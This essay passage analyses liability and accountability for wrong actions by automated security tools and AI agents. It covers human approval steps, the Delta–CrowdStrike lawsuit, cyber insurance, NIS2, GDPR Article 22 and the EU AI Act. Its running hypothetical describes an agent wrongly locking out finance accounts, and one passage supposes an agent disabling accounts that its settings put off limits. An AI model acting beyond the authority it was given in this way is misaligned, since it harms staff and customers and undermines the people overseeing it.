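One view is that requiring human approval makes someone answerable for a wrong action. If a named person has to approve each serious action, managers can't blame the software, and anyone harmed by the action has somebody to ask. People also tend to take more care over a decision that carries their name. Professionals often sign for work that depends partly on other people, as when a doctor prescribes based on a laboratory test, and most of us prefer that they sign.

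University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* supports the opposite view. According to this source, talk of a "human in the loop" reassures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine, but in practice shared control makes accountability harder to assign. An approval log contains the analyst's name forty times an hour, but usually not the names of the people who chose the confidence threshold, designed the screen or decided that one analyst was enough for the night.

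Both views seem right about some approval steps, so a company has to check its own. An approver has real control if the request contains the facts needed to spot a mistake, there is time to read it, refusing stops the action, and the approver won't get into trouble for refusing. The payday cases fail in different ways. The finance manager knew enough to stop the lockout, but the request timed out while he slept. The analyst could have stopped it, but nobody had told her about the conference.

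In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts accepted more than half of the agent's false alarms. If a company finds a similar rate in its own tests with planted errors, it can't fairly call one analyst careless for doing what most of her colleagues would have done. I would divide the blame by what each person could control. The approver would answer for ignoring evidence that was on the screen, and the workflow's owner would answer for the number of requests, the deadline and whatever the screen left out.

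### Who pays: contracts between customer and supplier

A contract for security software usually limits what the supplier owes if the product fails. It commonly caps the amount at the past twelve months' fees and often excludes indirect losses, such as lost sales. Suppose the payday lockout costs the company $150,000 in bank charges, overtime and compensation, and the company pays the agent's supplier $60,000 a year. Under those terms, the company would recover at most $60,000, and perhaps nothing if a court considered all the losses indirect.

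Suppliers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. Software can make the same mistake at thousands of customers at once, and few suppliers could survive paying for all the damage. But a cap also means that the supplier, which controls the testing, bears only a small part of the loss when the testing is poor. Customers can try to negotiate a higher cap for wrongful automated actions, though small customers will probably have to accept the standard terms.

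#### Delta against CrowdStrike

The biggest current test of such a cap concerns a faulty update rather than a wrong verdict about a threat. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon security software. The update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *Delta Must Face Passenger Lawsuit Over Massive CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

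Delta says it lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any liability in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If he is right, Delta would recover less than 2% of its claimed loss.

Delta's best way around the cap is to prove gross negligence, which lawyers told TechTarget would override it. They described gross negligence as recklessly ignoring a known danger of severe damage. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. Testing the update on a few machines first would very likely have revealed the fault, because it crashed them.

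On 16 May 2025, the judge let the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead and narrowed a fraud claim. She cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling is little guide to how the case will end. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports that the judge acknowledged the cap. CRN adds that she was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract.

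The trespass claim may matter more for AI agents. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike therefore had no permission to make this change to its computers. A customer could make a similar argument if an agent disabled accounts that the customer's settings had put off limits. Those settings would then be evidence in court, which is another reason to keep old versions of them.

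The case is still open. In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that the two sides were still gathering evidence. No court appears to have decided since then whether the cap holds.

CrowdStrike also blames Delta for recovering slowly, and filed its own suit arguing this. Delta's chief executive said the airline depended more on Windows than its competitors did (Fortune, 2024). The supplier in the payday case would probably make a similar argument by asking why nobody outside the finance team could release the wages.

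Even a win for Delta might be less valuable than it sounds. Kolochenko, quoted in Security Management, says most security vendors exclude or cap these damages, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers. Even with the cap, the outage is expensive for CrowdStrike. Nearly two years afterward, it recorded $18.1 million of related expenses in a single quarter, after insurance. That is more than it would owe Delta under the cap, though the expenses also cover other lawsuits and government inquiries.

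#### The people further down the chain

Delta passengers sued CrowdStrike, with which they had no contract. A federal court dismissed the case because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services, even against a company that isn't an airline (CrowdStrike published the ruling's reasoning). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Passengers have done better against Delta. In May 2025 a judge let some of them pursue refunds and claims over delayed flights, and in January 2026 he revived some claims he had dismissed (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

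So the airline has to defend itself in court against its customers over a fault in someone else's software. The employees in the payday case would likewise claim their wages from their employer, regardless of how much the employer can recover from the agent's supplier.

The rule that protected CrowdStrike is specific to airlines, and security suppliers may face more liability in other industries. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss negligence and gross negligence claims by Celsius, a failed cryptocurrency lender, against Cloudflare. The claims concern how Cloudflare issued and managed access keys for a cryptocurrency platform, not an automated response.

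#### Monitoring providers and model companies

When an outside provider watches a company's systems at night, the limits on its authority also help determine who pays. If the contract lets the provider isolate only laptops and it disables six finance accounts, it has exceeded its authority, and the customer has a strong complaint. If the contract only lets the provider notify the customer, and it phoned at 02:20, the customer is responsible for the harm done while nobody answered.

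An AI agent can add another company to the chain. The provider may run a security firm's agent, which uses a language model from an AI laboratory. Each company signs a separate contract with the next and probably limits its own liability, so the customer may be unable to hold the company whose mistake caused the lockout responsible. Before signing, a customer should ask who is responsible if the model behaves differently after an update that the customer didn't choose and may not know about.

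Some suppliers promise compensation for certain missed attacks but not for needless lockouts. CrowdStrike offers customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach. The warranty might help the company whose agent dismissed a real attack, if its conditions are met. It would not help in the payday case, because there was no breach. Such a warranty could give a supplier a small financial reason to prefer software that acts too readily.

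#### Insurance

Cyber insurance has a similar gap. Policies often distinguish between losses from an attack and losses from a system failure, and some cover only attacks. The payday lockout involved no attacker, so the company would need cover for system failures. The lockout would also have to last longer than the policy's waiting period, which is commonly eight hours or more. An insurer might also argue that the lockout wasn't a system failure, since the software did what the company had configured it to do.

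Insurers have begun to address AI in their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some cyber insurers have instead added wording that confirms cover for attacks involving AI. Neither change clearly establishes whether the payday case would be covered, so a company that lets an agent disable accounts should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a wrongful lockout.

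Compensation from other sources can also complicate an insurance claim. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer told a court it owed United Airlines nothing for the July 2024 outage because third parties had already fully compensated the airline.

### What European law requires

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a security action that an AI agent took by itself. General laws still apply, and three European ones are the most directly relevant.

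#### Management duties under NIS2

Under Article 20 of the NIS2 directive, an organisation's management body must approve cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and it "can be held liable" for infringements (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). Its members must also take training. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for them.

These measures, listed in Article 21 (official text on EUR-Lex), include handling incidents, keeping the business running, managing suppliers' security and checking whether the measures work. The article doesn't mention AI agents, but using one to disable accounts is plainly part of handling incidents. A board therefore ought to approve the policy agents act under and ask for figures on how often they are wrong, though it wouldn't have to approve each workflow.

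One mistaken lockout doesn't by itself make a director liable, because the duty is to have proper measures, and even good ones sometimes fail. Directors would be at greater risk of liability if they had never asked what the agent could do. Each EU country writes the liability rules into its own law, so the consequences vary. At the most important organisations, authorities can, as a last resort, seek to have a chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company.

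The lockout might be a reportable incident, since NIS2 covers severe disruption and financial loss whether or not an attacker caused them. A late payroll probably wouldn't count as "severe", but a hospital's agent disabling every doctor's account might. Under the directive, the mere act of notifying doesn't increase an organisation's liability, so organisations have one less reason not to report.

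#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

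Losing a work mailbox for a few hours is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It would be different if the agent labelled an employee as the thief and the company's software then suspended her without pay. The 900 employees affected on payday suffered more than the six whose accounts the agent disabled, but the agent had made no decision about the 900, so Article 22 would be an awkward basis for their complaint.

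In the nearest ruling, from April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers its systems flagged for fraud. Uber said that its staff reviewed these cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. The case concerned fraud rather than a cyberattack, but deactivating a driver's account is much like an automated lockout, with far worse consequences for the person affected.

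In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent's verdict might count as the decision if the approver almost always follows it. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an "approve" button, and its approval statistics could be used against it.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". A later draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026)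 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The present Article 22 applies until they finish.

#### The AI Act's oversight rules

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and the Act mentions the danger of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An approver who met these conditions would be much less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

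Most security agents are probably outside these rules. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble says that components meant only for cybersecurity don't count. A tool that also monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour may be high-risk under the employment category. A company that uses one agent to detect intruders and evaluate staff should therefore take legal advice.

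The rules are also not yet in force for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

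A revised EU law on defective products covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't help a company that paid its staff late.

### Are security chiefs personally at risk?

Two American cases have made security chiefs nervous. Neither concerned an automated action.

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's security chief when hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers in 2016. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security, but Sullivan didn't tell it about the theft. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals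 court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The second case followed the discovery in 2020 that spies had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue those about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again.

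Both cases depended on what the security chief told people or failed to tell them. A chief whose agent locks out the finance team is in a very different position if he reports it accurately. His risk would rise if he told investors that a person approves every lockout while knowing about the 30-minute timeout. He might not know about the timeout, since some product settings make automatic action look as if it needs approval.

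Shareholders brought seven lawsuits on CrowdStrike's behalf against its officers and directors over the July 2024 outage, and courts had dismissed all seven by the end of April 2026. CrowdStrike has agreed to cover legal costs and judgments for its directors and certain executive officers. A security chief at another company has reason to check whether a similar agreement covers them, because the title doesn't always make its holder a legal officer of the company.

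The night analyst is more likely to lose her job for approving a mistaken lockout than to be sued over it. A lawsuit against her is unlikely because employers are usually legally liable for mistakes their staff make at work.
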